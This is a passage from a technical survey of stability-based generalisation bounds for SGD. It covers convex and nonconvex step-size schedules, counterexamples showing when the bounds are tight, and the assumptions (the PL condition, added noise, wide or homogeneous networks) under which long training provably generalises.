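The argument also relies on smoothness. On the loss |w|, two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 that take a step of size 0.1 land at −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. Rounding can have a similar effect even when the loss is convex and smooth. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) analyses SGD that rounds its weights to a fixed grid after each step. With more than one parameter, a shared step can then push the runs apart, and within the first epoch the uniform stability can grow in proportion to T² instead of T.

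### Strongly convex losses

A loss is strongly convex with constant γ if it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction. Shared steps then pull the runs together. If the step size η is constant and at most 1/β, each shared step multiplies their distance by at most 1 − ηγ, so

E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − ηγ)E[δ_t] + 2ηG/n.

The distance grows until the pull cancels the pushes, which happens at 2G/(γn). The uniform stability is therefore at most

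2G²/(γn),

no matter how long SGD trains. For γ = 0.01, G = 1 and n = 50,000, this is 0.004. Zhang and colleagues prove that the dependence on γ and n is the best possible.

The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit away from the minimum, so no finite G bounds it everywhere. Hardt and colleagues therefore move the parameters back to the edge of a fixed ball whenever an SGD step takes them outside, and take G to be the largest gradient norm inside the ball.

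Adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss makes it strongly convex with γ = μ, but a large penalty also changes which weights minimise the loss. Zhang and colleagues show that for linear models on well-spread data, a μ as small as about 1/n⁴ keeps the stability of order 1/n on average over datasets. But their theorem also requires a step size of at most μ/(2β²). With n = 50,000, β = 1 and the smallest μ, that limit is below 10⁻¹⁹, so SGD would hardly move.

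### Nonconvex losses

On a nonconvex loss, a shared step can move the runs farther apart. Smoothness limits the difference between their gradients to β times the distance between the runs, so the step multiplies that distance by at most 1 + βη_t. The loss −βw²/2, which has a hilltop at w = 0, reaches this limit because its gradient is −βw, so each step multiplies both w and the distance between the runs by 1 + βη_t. On the quartic loss from the first section, a tiny difference between the runs near the hilltop can therefore send them into different valleys.

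With a constant step size, these factors multiply to (1 + βη)^T. For β = 1, η = 0.01 and 500,000 steps, this exceeds 10²⁰⁰⁰. Hardt and colleagues instead use non-increasing step sizes η_t ≤ c/t. The factors from step t₀ to step T then multiply to at most about (T/t₀)^{βc}, which grows polynomially in T instead of exponentially.

This is still large if t₀ is small, because the earliest steps are the longest and have the most time to be amplified. But SGD usually meets the differing example late. The chance of meeting it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until SGD meets it the two runs are identical. The proof therefore gives up on the runs that meet it early. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, they contribute at most t₀/n to the stability:

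ε ≤ t₀/n + G·E[δ_T | δ_{t₀} = 0].

For the remaining runs, let D_t be the expected distance after t steps, given that it was zero after t₀ steps. It satisfies

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 + βc/t)D_t + 2cG/(tn).

The last term is the push from the differing example, which SGD picks with probability 1/n. The steps that follow amplify a push at step t by at most about (T/t)^{βc}. Adding up the amplified pushes after step t₀ gives

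D_T ≤ (2cG/n) T^{βc} Σ_{t>t₀} t^{−βc−1} ≤ (2G/(βn)) (T/t₀)^{βc}.

(An exact calculation has n − 1 in place of n.) The stability is therefore at most

t₀/n + (2G²/(βn)) (T/t₀)^{βc}

for any choice of t₀. A later t₀ abandons more runs but leaves less time for amplification in the others. The sum is smallest at t₀ = (2cG²)^{1/(βc+1)} T^{βc/(βc+1)}, which gives the theorem for nonconvex losses:

ε ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cG²)^{1/(βc+1)} · T^{βc/(βc+1)}.

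The bound grows as T^{βc/(βc+1)}/n. For βc = 1, this is √T/n, so doubling the number of steps raises the bound by 41 per cent. For large βc, it is nearly proportional to T.

The table gives the full bound for n = 50,000 and ten epochs of single-example steps, so T = 500,000, with c = G = 1.

| Smoothness constant β | Best t₀ | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 7,900 | 0.24 |
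| 3 | 22,400 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 41,600 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 161,500 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 442,000 | 8.9 |

Since the loss is at most 1, the bound is vacuous once β reaches about 4. For β = 100, the best t₀ is almost nine epochs into the run, by which time SGD has almost certainly used the differing example.

*Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (2022) states the same limit in terms of training time. The bound is useful only while T is at most of order n^{(βc+1)/(βc)}. With the constants above, that allows about 6,250 epochs for β = 1 but only 20 for β = 3.

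β must be at least as large as the sharpness, and Cohen and colleagues measured a sharpness of about 200 in a small image classifier, far beyond this range. A smaller c can compensate. With β = 200 and c = 0.005, βc is 1 again and the bound falls to about 0.003, but the step sizes then add up to only about 0.07 over all 500,000 steps.

### Are the nonconvex bounds tight?

Zhang and colleagues test the nonconvex analysis on a quadratic loss,

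f(w; z) = ½wᵀAw − y xᵀw,

where an example z consists of an input vector x and a number y. The matrix A sets the curvature, which is −β along one direction v. No example has a component along v except the one that differs, whose input is v in S and −v in S′, with y = ½ in both. Every shared step multiplies the distance between the runs by exactly 1 + βη_t, and every meeting with the differing example adds another η_t. The runs therefore separate as fast as smoothness allows.

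In their argument for this loss, SGD has met the differing example by step n with probability of at least 63 per cent, and the remaining steps amplify the distance by about (T/n)^{βc}. For step sizes of about c/t, with βc below 0.1 and T > n, they obtain a uniform stability of at least

T^{βc}/(6n^{1+βc}).

This is smaller than the upper bound of Hardt and colleagues whenever T^{βc/(βc+1)} is less than n, which for βc = 0.1 means any T up to n¹¹. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the upper bound was too loose, and proposed a matching one for T > n:

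ε ≤ 16G² T^{βc}/n^{1+βc}.

With β = c = G = 1 and ten epochs on 50,000 examples, this would be 0.0032 instead of 0.04.

However, a counterexample with a single weight shows that the proposed upper bound is false. Suppose all examples but one have a hill-shaped loss, equal to 1 − w²/2 for |w| ≤ 1 and flattening out smoothly to 0 at |w| = 2. In S′, the remaining example's loss rises smoothly from 0 at w = −1 to 1 at w = 1, with a slope of 1 at w = 0. In S, its loss is the same curve reflected about w = 0. All of these losses lie between 0 and 1 and have β = G = 1, so they satisfy the assumptions of both theorems.

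Two runs of SGD start at the top of the hill, w = 0, with step sizes 1/t. They stay there until they sample the differing example at some step t₀, which moves one run to 1/t₀ and the other to −1/t₀. Each later step t multiplies both positions by 1 + 1/t, so by step T they have grown by a factor of about T/t₀. If t₀ is at most 706, one run ends up above 1 and the other below −1, and their losses on the differing example are 1 and 0. SGD samples the example that early with a probability of about 1.4 per cent, so the uniform stability is at least 0.014, more than four times the proposed bound of 0.0032.

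The proof mishandles the step at which SGD first samples the differing example. That step certainly pushes the runs apart, by up to 2cG/t, but the proof uses Hardt and colleagues' estimate for runs that have not yet sampled the example, in which a push at any given step has a probability of only 1/n. It therefore underestimates the effect of sampling the example early, which is rare but leaves the most time for the difference between the runs to grow.

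The hill example also shows that Hardt and colleagues' bound is nearly tight in this case, since the true stability lies between 0.014 and 0.04. For other values of βc, a meeting separates the runs completely if it happens before a step of order T^{βc/(βc+1)}, the same order as the best t₀ in the proof. The rate T^{βc/(βc+1)}/n therefore cannot be improved without further assumptions. The lower bound by Zhang and colleagues still holds, but it is not the best possible.

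### Constant step sizes

Practitioners often keep the step size constant for long stretches of training. Zhang and colleagues prove that for constant steps, the quadratic construction gives a uniform stability of at least

e^{aT/2}/n²,

where a is about βη. The stability can grow this large only because the quadratic loss has no limits. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the stability cannot exceed 1, and if it is Lipschitz, two runs can be at most 2GηT apart.

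The hill satisfies both conditions, but constant steps still give poor stability on it. With η = 0.01, sampling the differing example moves the runs to 0.01 and −0.01, and they need another 463 steps to reach 1 and −1. After one epoch of 50,000 steps, there is a 63 per cent probability that SGD sampled the example at least 463 steps earlier, so the uniform stability is at least 0.63. After ten epochs it is almost 1. A proof that uses only smoothness, a Lipschitz constant and a bounded loss therefore cannot guarantee a small uniform stability for constant steps of this size over several epochs.

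Full-batch gradient descent does even worse, because it uses the differing example at every step, so its two runs differ from the first step. On the hill, with η = 0.01, they always separate completely after about 1,100 steps. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for gradient descent on nonconvex losses. In their SGD experiments, however, networks trained on datasets that differed in one example moved apart much more slowly than the exponential bound allows.

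What happens on the hill depends on where SGD starts. If it starts at w = 0.1 instead of at the top, a step on the differing example puts the two runs at 0.11 and 0.09. Both then roll down the same side, and the difference between them shrinks as the hill flattens. But uniform stability covers every possible dataset, and for any starting point, some dataset puts the top of the hill there.

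## Can one step-size schedule give both fast convergence and a stability guarantee?

On convex losses, one schedule can give both fast convergence and a stability guarantee. On nonconvex losses, the schedule the stability theorem needs makes the convergence guarantee nearly worthless, and the schedule that converges fast makes the stability bound vacuous for any run of more than one pass over the data. Both theorems depend on the sum of the step sizes, H = Σ η_t. A larger H lets SGD descend further, but it also lets two runs on nearly identical datasets move further apart. This separation grows at most in proportion to H on convex losses, but can grow exponentially on nonconvex ones.

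### Balancing the two errors on convex losses

Hardt and colleagues add a bound on the optimisation error to their bound on stability. The optimisation bound is a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin. Let w* be the weights that minimise the training loss, and D their distance from the starting point. One SGD step changes the squared distance to w* as follows:

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

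Because the loss is convex, the inner product averaged over the random example is at least F_S(w_t) − F_S(w*). The last term is at most η²G². Summing over T steps and dividing by 2ηT, we find that the excess training loss, averaged over the run, is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. The same bound holds for the average of the iterates, since the value of a convex function at an average of points is at most the average of its values at those points.

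That averaged iterate has a uniform stability of at most ηTG²/n. Its expected population loss therefore exceeds the expected minimum of the training loss by at most

D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ηTG²/n.

The sum is smallest at η = (D/G)√(n/(T(n + 2T))), where it equals

DG√(1/T + 2/n).

This is √3·DG/√n after one pass and falls towards √2·DG/√n with more passes. For n = 50,000 and D = G = 1, the table compares this balanced step size with D/(G√T), which minimises the optimisation error alone.

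| Passes | Balanced step size | Bound on the excess | Step size for optimisation alone | Bound on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0077 | 0.0045 | 0.0089 |
| 10 | 0.00031 | 0.0065 | 0.0014 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.000032 | 0.0063 | 0.00045 | 0.045 |

For a single pass, the choice hardly matters. For long runs, the balanced step size shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so H levels off at about (D/G)√(n/2), or 158 here. Extra passes then do little harm and bring little benefit.

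The older theory allowed only one pass because it required a fresh example at every step. Its bound is the lowest population loss plus DG/√n, which is 0.0045 in this example. The bound for many passes adds √2 times as much, but to the lowest training loss, which on average is no higher than the lowest population loss and may be considerably lower.

Full-batch gradient descent can also reach an excess risk of order 1/√n, but it needs more gradients than SGD. On convex losses, its optimisation error falls as 1/T and its stability bound grows as T/n, so about √n steps balance them. Each step computes n gradients, so for n = 50,000 the total is about 11 million, compared with 50,000 for one pass of SGD.

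If the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, steps of 1/(γt) give both fast convergence and stability. Hardt and colleagues prove a uniform stability of order 1/n for these steps, however long the run. Strong convexity also implies the PL condition, under which the recursion for the excess loss gives an optimisation error of order (ln T)/T.

### A limit on every method

With only n examples, no algorithm can make the sum of its stability error and optimisation error arbitrarily small. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) derives this limit from the fact that the sum is an upper bound on the excess population loss. For smooth convex losses on a bounded region, every algorithm has an excess loss of at least a/√n on its hardest data distribution, where a depends on the smoothness constant and the size of the region. Stability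 and optimisation error, each taken in the worst case, must therefore add up to at least a/√n.

Because stability and optimisation error must sum to at least a/√n, a bound on stability also limits how fast an algorithm can converge. Suppose an algorithm's stability after T steps is at most s(T)/n. On a dataset of n = 4s(T)²/a² examples, a/√n equals a²/(2s(T)), and stability accounts for at most half of that. The optimisation error must then be at least a²/(4s(T)). If the algorithm's convergence rate does not depend on n, this limit holds for every n.

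Gradient descent has a stability of order T/n, so its optimisation error cannot fall faster than 1/T, which is its known rate. Nesterov's accelerated method converges as 1/T², so its stability must worsen at least as fast as T²/n, and Chen and colleagues prove a matching stability bound for quadratic losses. For SGD with steps of order 1/t, the stability bound grows as (ln T)/n, so the error can fall no faster than 1/ln T. SGD with a constant step size has a stability of order T/n, but gradient noise keeps its error from reaching the corresponding limit of 1/T.

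### Steps of c/t in the convergence proof

The stability theorem for nonconvex losses requires steps of at most c/t. Ghadimi and Lan's convergence proof also works for varying steps. Adding up its one-step inequalities gives

Σ η_t E‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ + βσ² Σ η_t².

Dividing by H bounds an average of the squared gradient in which each iterate counts in proportion to its step size. For η_t = c/t with c ≤ 1/β, the squared steps add up to at most c²π²/6, and H is at least c ln T. The bound is therefore

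(2Δ + βσ²c²π²/6)/(c ln T).

With step size 1/t and all constants equal to 1, the theorem's bound on ε² is about 3.64/ln T. Guaranteeing ε = 0.1 therefore requires ln T ≈ 364, or about 10¹⁵⁸ steps, compared with 80,000 for the best constant step size. After 80,000 steps of size 1/t, the theorem guarantees only ε ≈ 0.57. This guarantee mostly concerns the beginning of the run, since the first 283 steps carry about half of the total weight.

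Increasing c does not solve the problem, because the stability bound then worsens quickly. The stability theorem still allows a larger c, but the convergence proof requires capping the first few steps at 1/β. The table shows what both theorems give for ten passes over 50,000 examples, again with all constants equal to 1.

| Step size | Sum of steps H | Guaranteed gradient length | Bound on uniform stability |
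|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 14 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 10/t, capped at 1 | 118 | 0.4 | 4.4 (vacuous) |
| Constant, 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.06 | about 10 (vacuous) |

Steps of order 1/t are slow in practice too. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared steps proportional to 1/t and 1/√t when training the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network learned faster and reached a higher test accuracy with 1/√t. Stability theory gives no reason to prefer 1/√t, so the higher test accuracy is a warning against choosing a schedule by its stability bound.

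### The fast schedule in the stability proof

On a nonconvex loss, T steps of size 1/√T can multiply the distance between two runs by up to about exp(β√T). For the run of 80,000 steps with η = 0.005, this upper limit is 1.005⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷³.

The proof avoids part of this growth by conceding the runs in which SGD meets the differing example within the first t₀ steps. For a constant step size, the bound becomes

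t₀/n + (2G²/(βn))((1 + βη)^{T−t₀} − 1).

The best t₀ is only about 920 steps before the end of the run. The bound is then about 79,300/n, which is vacuous for 50,000 examples because it equals 1.6. It is almost the same as T/n, which bounds the probability that SGD ever samples the differing example during the run.

With 8 million examples, the same bound is 0.01, so both theorems cover this run, but SGD uses only 1 per cent of the training set. Reaching ε = 0.05 takes 1.28 million steps and raises the bound to 0.16. Ma and colleagues point out that T/n bounds are informative only if training leaves most examples unused, which is not how practitioners train networks.

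Intermediate schedules have the same problem. Even with exact gradients, the convergence bound cannot fall below ε² unless H, the sum of the step sizes, is at least 2Δ/ε², which is 200 for ε = 0.1. On a convex loss, H = 200 gives a stability bound of 2G²H/n = 0.008 for 50,000 examples. On a nonconvex loss, small steps with the same sum can amplify a difference between two runs by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. Steps of order 1/t avoid this only because their sum grows no faster than ln T.

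Common training techniques don't reduce the amplification enough. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay of strength μ replaces β with β − μ in the amplification factor. For H = 200 and β = 1, keeping the factor below n = 50,000 would take μ ≈ 0.95, which is almost as large as β, the sharpest curvature of the loss. In their analysis, dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, replaces G with a smaller value. This makes each push that separates the runs smaller but leaves the amplification unchanged.

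### Where lower bounds confirm the conflict

So far, the comparison has used only upper bounds, and a weak upper bound may just reflect a weak proof. For steps of order 1/t, however, the slowness is real. For any step sizes up to 1/β, the shallow bowl of Drori and Shamir keeps the squared gradient above

Δ/(25 max{1/β, H})

throughout the run, with high probability. With steps of c/t, this is of order 1/ln T, the same as the upper bound. The constant 25 makes the result weak at modest accuracy: with steps of 1/t and all constants equal to 1, it rules out only runs of fewer than about 30 steps for ε = 0.1, but for ε = 0.01 it requires about 10¹⁷³.

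A one-parameter loss with no noise shows the slowdown at ε = 0.1. Suppose F_S(w) = w²/100 and training starts at w = 10, where the loss is 1 and the slope is 0.2. Gradient descent must halve w to reduce the slope to 0.1. This takes 35 steps of size 1, or about 6,900 steps of size 0.005. With step size 1/t at step t, it takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps, because step t multiplies w by 1 − 0.02/t and the product of these factors over T steps shrinks only as T^{−0.02}.

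Lower bounds also confirm that the fast schedule can be unstable. The exponential lower bound of Zhang and colleagues does not show this for losses covered by the convergence theorem, because their quadratic losses are unbounded below, which makes the initial gap Δ infinite. The hill-shaped loss from the previous section lies between 0 and 1 and meets the assumptions of both theorems, with β = G = 1, Δ at most 1 and very little noise.

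On this loss, the convergence theorem guarantees ε = 0.1 after 80,000 steps of size 0.005. With steps this small, the two runs need about 1,060 steps after drawing the differing example to reach opposite sides of the hill. With 50,000 examples, SGD has a 79 per cent chance of drawing it early enough, so the uniform stability of this run is at least 0.79.

### Whether a joint guarantee is possible

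The fast schedule can have poor uniform stability and still have a small generalisation gap. Suppose that in the hill example all fresh data have the hill-shaped loss, and the training set contains one example of the other kind. That example changes the training loss by at most 1/n, so the gap is at most 0.00002, whichever side of the hill SGD ends on. Uniform stability is large only because it measures the difference in loss on the one example that pushed the two runs apart.

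The existing theorems therefore do not guarantee that the same run of SGD over several passes both reaches a small gradient quickly and generalises. The hill shows that a better bound on uniform stability cannot provide this guarantee without further assumptions. The fast schedule may still have a small generalisation gap, and it might be possible to prove this without using uniform stability.

The trade-off of Chen and colleagues does not rule out a joint guarantee either. Their basic inequality also holds for nonconvex losses, but it concerns the excess training loss, which can be large even when the gradient is small. A joint guarantee could average over realistic datasets instead of taking the worst one, or assume more about the loss. For example, Ma and colleagues obtain a bound for steps of order 1/√t in certain networks whose output scales with a power of the weights.

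## Which extra assumptions make long training provably safe?

To obtain guarantees for long training on nonconvex losses, researchers have restricted the data, the loss or the network, changed the algorithm, or measured success differently. Each approach must either keep the shared steps from driving two runs apart or show that the separation does little harm.

| Added assumption or change | Why the gap stays small | How the bound grows with T |
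|---|---|---|
| Typical data and a good starting point | Shared steps amplify differences less | A power of T, for at most one pass |
| PL condition | Each run's solution also fits the other run's data | Not at all, once training has converged |
| Random noise in every step | The noise hides the effect of one example | As the square root of the summed step sizes |
| Gap between gradients, not losses | SGD rarely meets the differing example | As √(T/n), for less than one pass |
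| Very wide network near its start | The loss is almost convex there | Hardly at all |
| Homogeneous network | The direction of the weights moves in steps of order 1/t | As a power of T just below 1 |

### Typical data and a good starting point

For steps of c/t, Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bound the on-average stability of SGD, which averages over datasets from the actual distribution instead of taking the worst one. Their bound also depends on the starting weights w₁:

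((1 + 1/(cβ₁))/n) · (2cG²)^{1/(1+cβ₁)} · (E[F(w_T)] · T)^{cβ₁/(1+cβ₁)}.

This bound has the same form as that of Hardt and colleagues, but replaces the worst-case curvature constant β with a local curvature β₁. Up to logarithms, β₁ is at most the curvature of a single example's loss at w₁, averaged over examples, plus a term for how much the curvature can change as SGD moves away. That term is small if the starting loss and the gradient noise are small and the Hessian changes gradually. In that case, the rate at which two runs separate depends on the curvature along their paths.

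However, the theorem requires c to be at most 1/(16β²(ln T)²). For β = 1 and one pass over 50,000 examples, c can be at most 0.0005. If G = 1, SGD moves the weights by no more than 0.006 in the whole pass, and the original bound is already about 0.00004. The theorem therefore tightens an already tiny bound for runs that barely train. It also covers only one pass, because the analysis uses each example at most once.

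Curvature at the start is a poor guide to a long run in any case, because the sharpness often rises during training.

The more useful lesson concerns the choice of starting point. For convex losses and steps of c/√t, Kuzborskij and Lampert prove an on-average stability of order

√(c(F(w₁) − F*)) · T^{1/4}/n + cσ√T/n,

where F* is here the lowest population loss. The worst-case bound is of order √T/n. A run that starts close to the optimum is more stable, provided that the gradient noise is small. They propose comparing candidate starting points, such as networks already trained on related tasks, by their loss and curvature on the new data.

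### The PL condition

Charles and Papailiopoulos (2018) studied the stability of algorithms that converge to global minima under the PL condition, which makes every stationary point a global minimum. A short calculation shows why these algorithms generalise.

As before, let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with z′ in place of z_i, and let w and w′ be the weights after training on S and S⁽ⁱ⁾. The other n − 1 examples cancel in the identity

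[f(w′; z_i) − f(w; z_i)] + [f(w; z′) − f(w′; z′)] = n[F_S(w′) − F_S(w)] + n[F_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}(w) − F_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}(w′)].

Since z_i and z′ are interchangeable, both brackets on the left have the same expectation. Averaged over i, this expectation is the generalisation gap. On the right, suppose that w′ is a minimum of F_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}. Swapping one example changes the gradient by at most 2G/n, so the gradient of F_S at w′ has at most that length. The PL condition then bounds the excess of F_S(w′) over the minimum by 2G²/(μn²). The same holds for w on the other dataset, so the right-hand side is at most 4G²/(μn), and the expected gap is at most

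2G²/(μn).

For G = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, this bound is 0.0004, however long SGD trains. Strong convexity gives a bound of the same form because it pulls the two runs together. Under the PL condition the runs may end at distant minima, but the gap is still small because each minimum almost minimises the other run's training loss.

This argument needs very accurate training. If the runs stop where the gradient has length g, the bound becomes n(g + 2G/n)²/(2μ), so g must be of order G/n, which is 0.00002 here. With ordinary gradient noise, SGD on a parabola would need a step size of about 10⁻⁹ to reach a gradient that small. If some setting of the weights fits every example, the noise vanishes at the minimum, so larger constant steps work and the loss falls exponentially. Ma and colleagues list three papers that use the PL condition to allow constant step sizes over many passes, but call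 the condition restrictive and hard to relax.

Deep networks violate the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition at every saddle and plateau. Even where the condition holds, its constant μ may be tiny. If a network with gradient bound G = 1 fits n = 50,000 training examples exactly and still has a generalisation gap of 0.5, the bound 2G²/(μn) on that gap implies that μ is at most 0.00008.

### Adding noise to every step

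Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each update. The mathematics is simplest when every step uses the full gradient:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇F_S(w_t) + √(2ητ) ξ_t.

Here ξ_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and the temperature τ sets the strength of the noise. Replacing one training example shifts the mean of a step by at most 2ηG/n, while the noise has standard deviation √(2ητ) in every direction. If the shift is much smaller than the standard deviation, it is hard to tell from the new weights alone which dataset produced them.

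The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how distinguishable two distributions are. For two normal distributions with equal spread, it is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which is at most ηG²/(τn²) per step. These divergences add up over the run. Each one compares two steps from the same position, so the factor 1 + βη that drove two runs apart never enters. For a loss between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a uniform stability of at most

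(G/n) · √(Σ η_t/(2τ)).

Mou and colleagues (2018) proved a bound of this order for stochastic gradients with added noise. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) proved a bound that does not grow with training time for losses that rise steadily far from the origin. The gradients of such losses keep pulling two noisy runs back into the same region, where the noise gradually erases the difference between them.

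The noise raises the loss, and the increase grows with the number of parameters. In a valley, the average loss rises by about τ/2 for every curved direction. For G = 1, n = 50,000, step sizes that add up to 1,000 and τ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.045, but a million curved directions would add 50 to the loss. Reducing τ to 0.0000002 cuts the increase to 0.1 but raises the bound to 1, which is vacuous.

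The argument does not carry over to ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from the random choice of training examples. Replacing an example therefore changes the noise too, and some directions may have no noise at all. Ma and colleagues also describe the approach as hard to extend to ordinary SGD.

### Comparing gradients instead of losses

Convergence theory for nonconvex losses promises a small gradient of the training loss, so the natural counterpart is a small gradient of the population loss. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* bounds the expected difference between the two gradients by

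4ε + √(V/n),

where V is the variance of the gradient across fresh examples. Here ε measures how much replacing one training example changes the gradient on any example, instead of the loss.

The proof bounds ε using the probability, at most T/n, that SGD ever samples the differing example. If it does, the gradients of the two runs differ by at most 2G, so ε ≤ 2G√(T/n). The bound doesn't depend on how far apart the runs drift, so step sizes can be as large as the convergence theorem allows. With about n^{2/3} steps of size n^{−1/3}, the gradient of the population loss falls to order n^{−1/6}.

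This provides the kind of joint guarantee that was missing for the loss, but only for a small part of one pass through the data. For n = 50,000, n^{2/3} is about 1,360 steps, or 2.7 per cent of the data. The constants are also so large that 4ε is 1.3G after those steps, although no gradient is longer than G. With all constants equal to 1, reducing the whole bound to 0.1 takes about 400,000 steps on a training set of 23 billion examples.

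The paper obtains the better rate n^{−1/4} under the strong growth condition, which requires the single-example gradients to shrink along with the full gradient. Reaching this rate takes on the order of √n steps of constant size, an even smaller fraction of a pass over the data.

### Wide networks near their starting point

When steps are small enough, only downward curvature drives two runs of gradient descent apart. If the curvature lies between −κ and β in every direction and the step size η is at most 1/β, a step on the same loss multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + ηκ, which doesn't depend on the upward curvature β. If the step sizes add up to no more than 1/κ, these steps together multiply any existing difference by at most e ≈ 2.7.

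Very wide networks have little downward curvature near their starting point, because each weight needs to move only slightly to change the output. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) used this to analyse gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer, where κ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. If the step sizes add up to 1,000, κ must be about 0.001, which requires on the order of a million neurons.

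Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extend the analysis to deep networks with smooth activation functions and the logistic loss. They assume that some weights with a very small training loss lie within a distance D of the random start. They also assume that the width is at least a depth-dependent constant times 4(6D)^{6L+4}, where L is the number of hidden layers. Full-batch gradient descent then brings the training loss below 4D²/(ηT), and the expected gap is at most

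(2.2/n) · E[Σ_t F_S(w_t)].

The sum appears because the gradient of the logistic loss on an example is at most proportional to the loss itself, so the differing example pushes the runs apart less and less as the training loss falls. Substituting the convergence rate gives a bound of order D²G₀²/n, where G₀ is the length of the gradient of the network's output at initialisation. The bound depends on T only through D, which grows logarithmically with T if the initialisation already separates the classes with some margin. G₀ can grow exponentially with depth.

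The width condition is far too strict to meet in practice, since the factor 4(6D)^{6L+4} is about 7 × 10¹⁷ for two hidden layers and D = 2. Taheri and colleagues nevertheless computed the bound for two-hidden-layer networks 250 to 600 neurons wide, trained to separate two classes of small images (MNIST and FashionMNIST) with 2,000 to 12,000 examples. The bound was not vacuous and followed the measured gap closely. They treat this as an approximation, because they could not check the width condition and used one dataset instead of an average over many. The close match also depends on the tasks being easy. If the training loss averaged 0.1 over ten passes of single-example steps, the same formula would give a bound of 2.2.

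With noisy labels, the training loss does not vanish near the initial weights, and the theorem then requires both a much larger width, of order n^{3L+3}, and stopping training after √n steps. For 50,000 examples and two hidden layers, that width is about 10⁴².

Networks can also learn in fewer steps and from fewer examples when their weights move far from their starting values. Taheri and colleagues study inputs made of d random signs, labelled by the product of the first two. Results for networks that stay near their starting weights need about d² steps and d² examples. A network with one hidden layer, quadratic activations and a step size equal to its width reaches almost perfect accuracy in about log d steps, using on the order of d examples up to logarithmic factors. At each step, the useful part of the weights roughly doubles while the random part grows more slowly. In their experiments,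 20 neurons and batches of 6d examples were enough. The result shows the value of large steps, but the proof draws fresh examples at every step, so it doesn't cover repeated passes over the same data.

### Networks in which only the direction of the weights matters

Ma and colleagues study homogeneous networks without assuming the PL condition or extreme width. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all weights by a positive number s multiplies the output by sᵏ, where k is the degree. A fully connected network with k layers, the activation max{0, x} and no constant terms has degree k. A normalised layer, which divides its weights by their length, adds nothing to the degree, so a deep network with normalised layers followed by three ordinary ones has degree 3.

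If such a network classifies inputs as +1 or −1 by the sign of its output Φ, its predictions depend only on the direction v = w/‖w‖. The loss is max{−yΦ, 0}, where y is the label: it is zero if the sign is right and equals the size of the output if it is wrong. This loss has degree k too, so its gradient at w is ‖w‖^{k−1} times its gradient at v. An SGD step then becomes

w_{t+1} = ‖w_t‖ · (v_t − η_t‖w_t‖^{k−2} ∇f(v_t; z_t)).

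The direction of the weights changes with an effective step size of η̃_t = η_t‖w_t‖^{k−2}. For k = 3, this is the actual step size times the norm of the weights.

The length shrinks during training. For a function of degree k, the inner product of w with the gradient is k times the function's value, which gives

‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² · (1 − 2kη̃_t f(v_t; z_t) + η̃_t²‖∇f(v_t; z_t)‖²).

Each misclassified example therefore pulls the weights towards zero, if the steps are small. If the training loss at v_t never falls below a/2, for some a > 0, then effective steps of about 2/(kat) make the expected squared length fall at least as fast as 1/t. The actual steps η̃_t/‖w_t‖^{k−2} are then of order t^{(k−4)/2} or larger, which is 1/√t for k = 3 and constant for k = 4. After 10,000 steps with k = 3, the weights are about a hundredth of their original length, and an actual step of 0.01 changes their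 direction as much as a step of 0.0001 would have at the original length.

The argument of Hardt and colleagues for steps of order 1/t now applies on the sphere of directions. One new effect is that rescaling the weights to length 1 stretches the distance between two runs slightly at every step, because the weights have shrunk. The resulting bound on the expected gap, measured at the directions, is

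(1 + 1/q) · (Gr)^{1/(q+1)} · T^{q/(q+1)}/n,

with q = (4c/a)(M + β/k) and r = (8c/(ka))(G + jn). M is the largest loss on the sphere, and c ≥ 1 is a constant in the step size. Since max{0, x} has a kink, Ma and colleagues require only that the gradient stay within j of the gradient of some β-smooth function.

The bound allows only slightly more than one pass. Suppose a = 0.1, k = 3, j = 0 and every other constant is 1. Then q is about 53, and for 50,000 examples the bound is 0.89 after one pass and 8.5 after ten, which is vacuous because the loss is at most 1. Even with a = 0.5, the bound becomes vacuous after about two passes. A kink of fixed size removes the advantage for large n, because T must then stay small relative to n. Smooth homogeneous activations such as max{0, x}² avoid this. A second theorem drops the Lipschitz assumption and allows slightly longer runs for some values of the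 constants.

The critical assumption is that the training loss never falls below a/2, where a is the lowest population loss that any direction can reach. Ma and colleagues motivate this floor by label noise. If the training loss fell below a/2, the gap between population and training loss would be at least a/2, so no theorem could guarantee a small gap without such a floor. A network that memorises its noisy labels violates the assumption.

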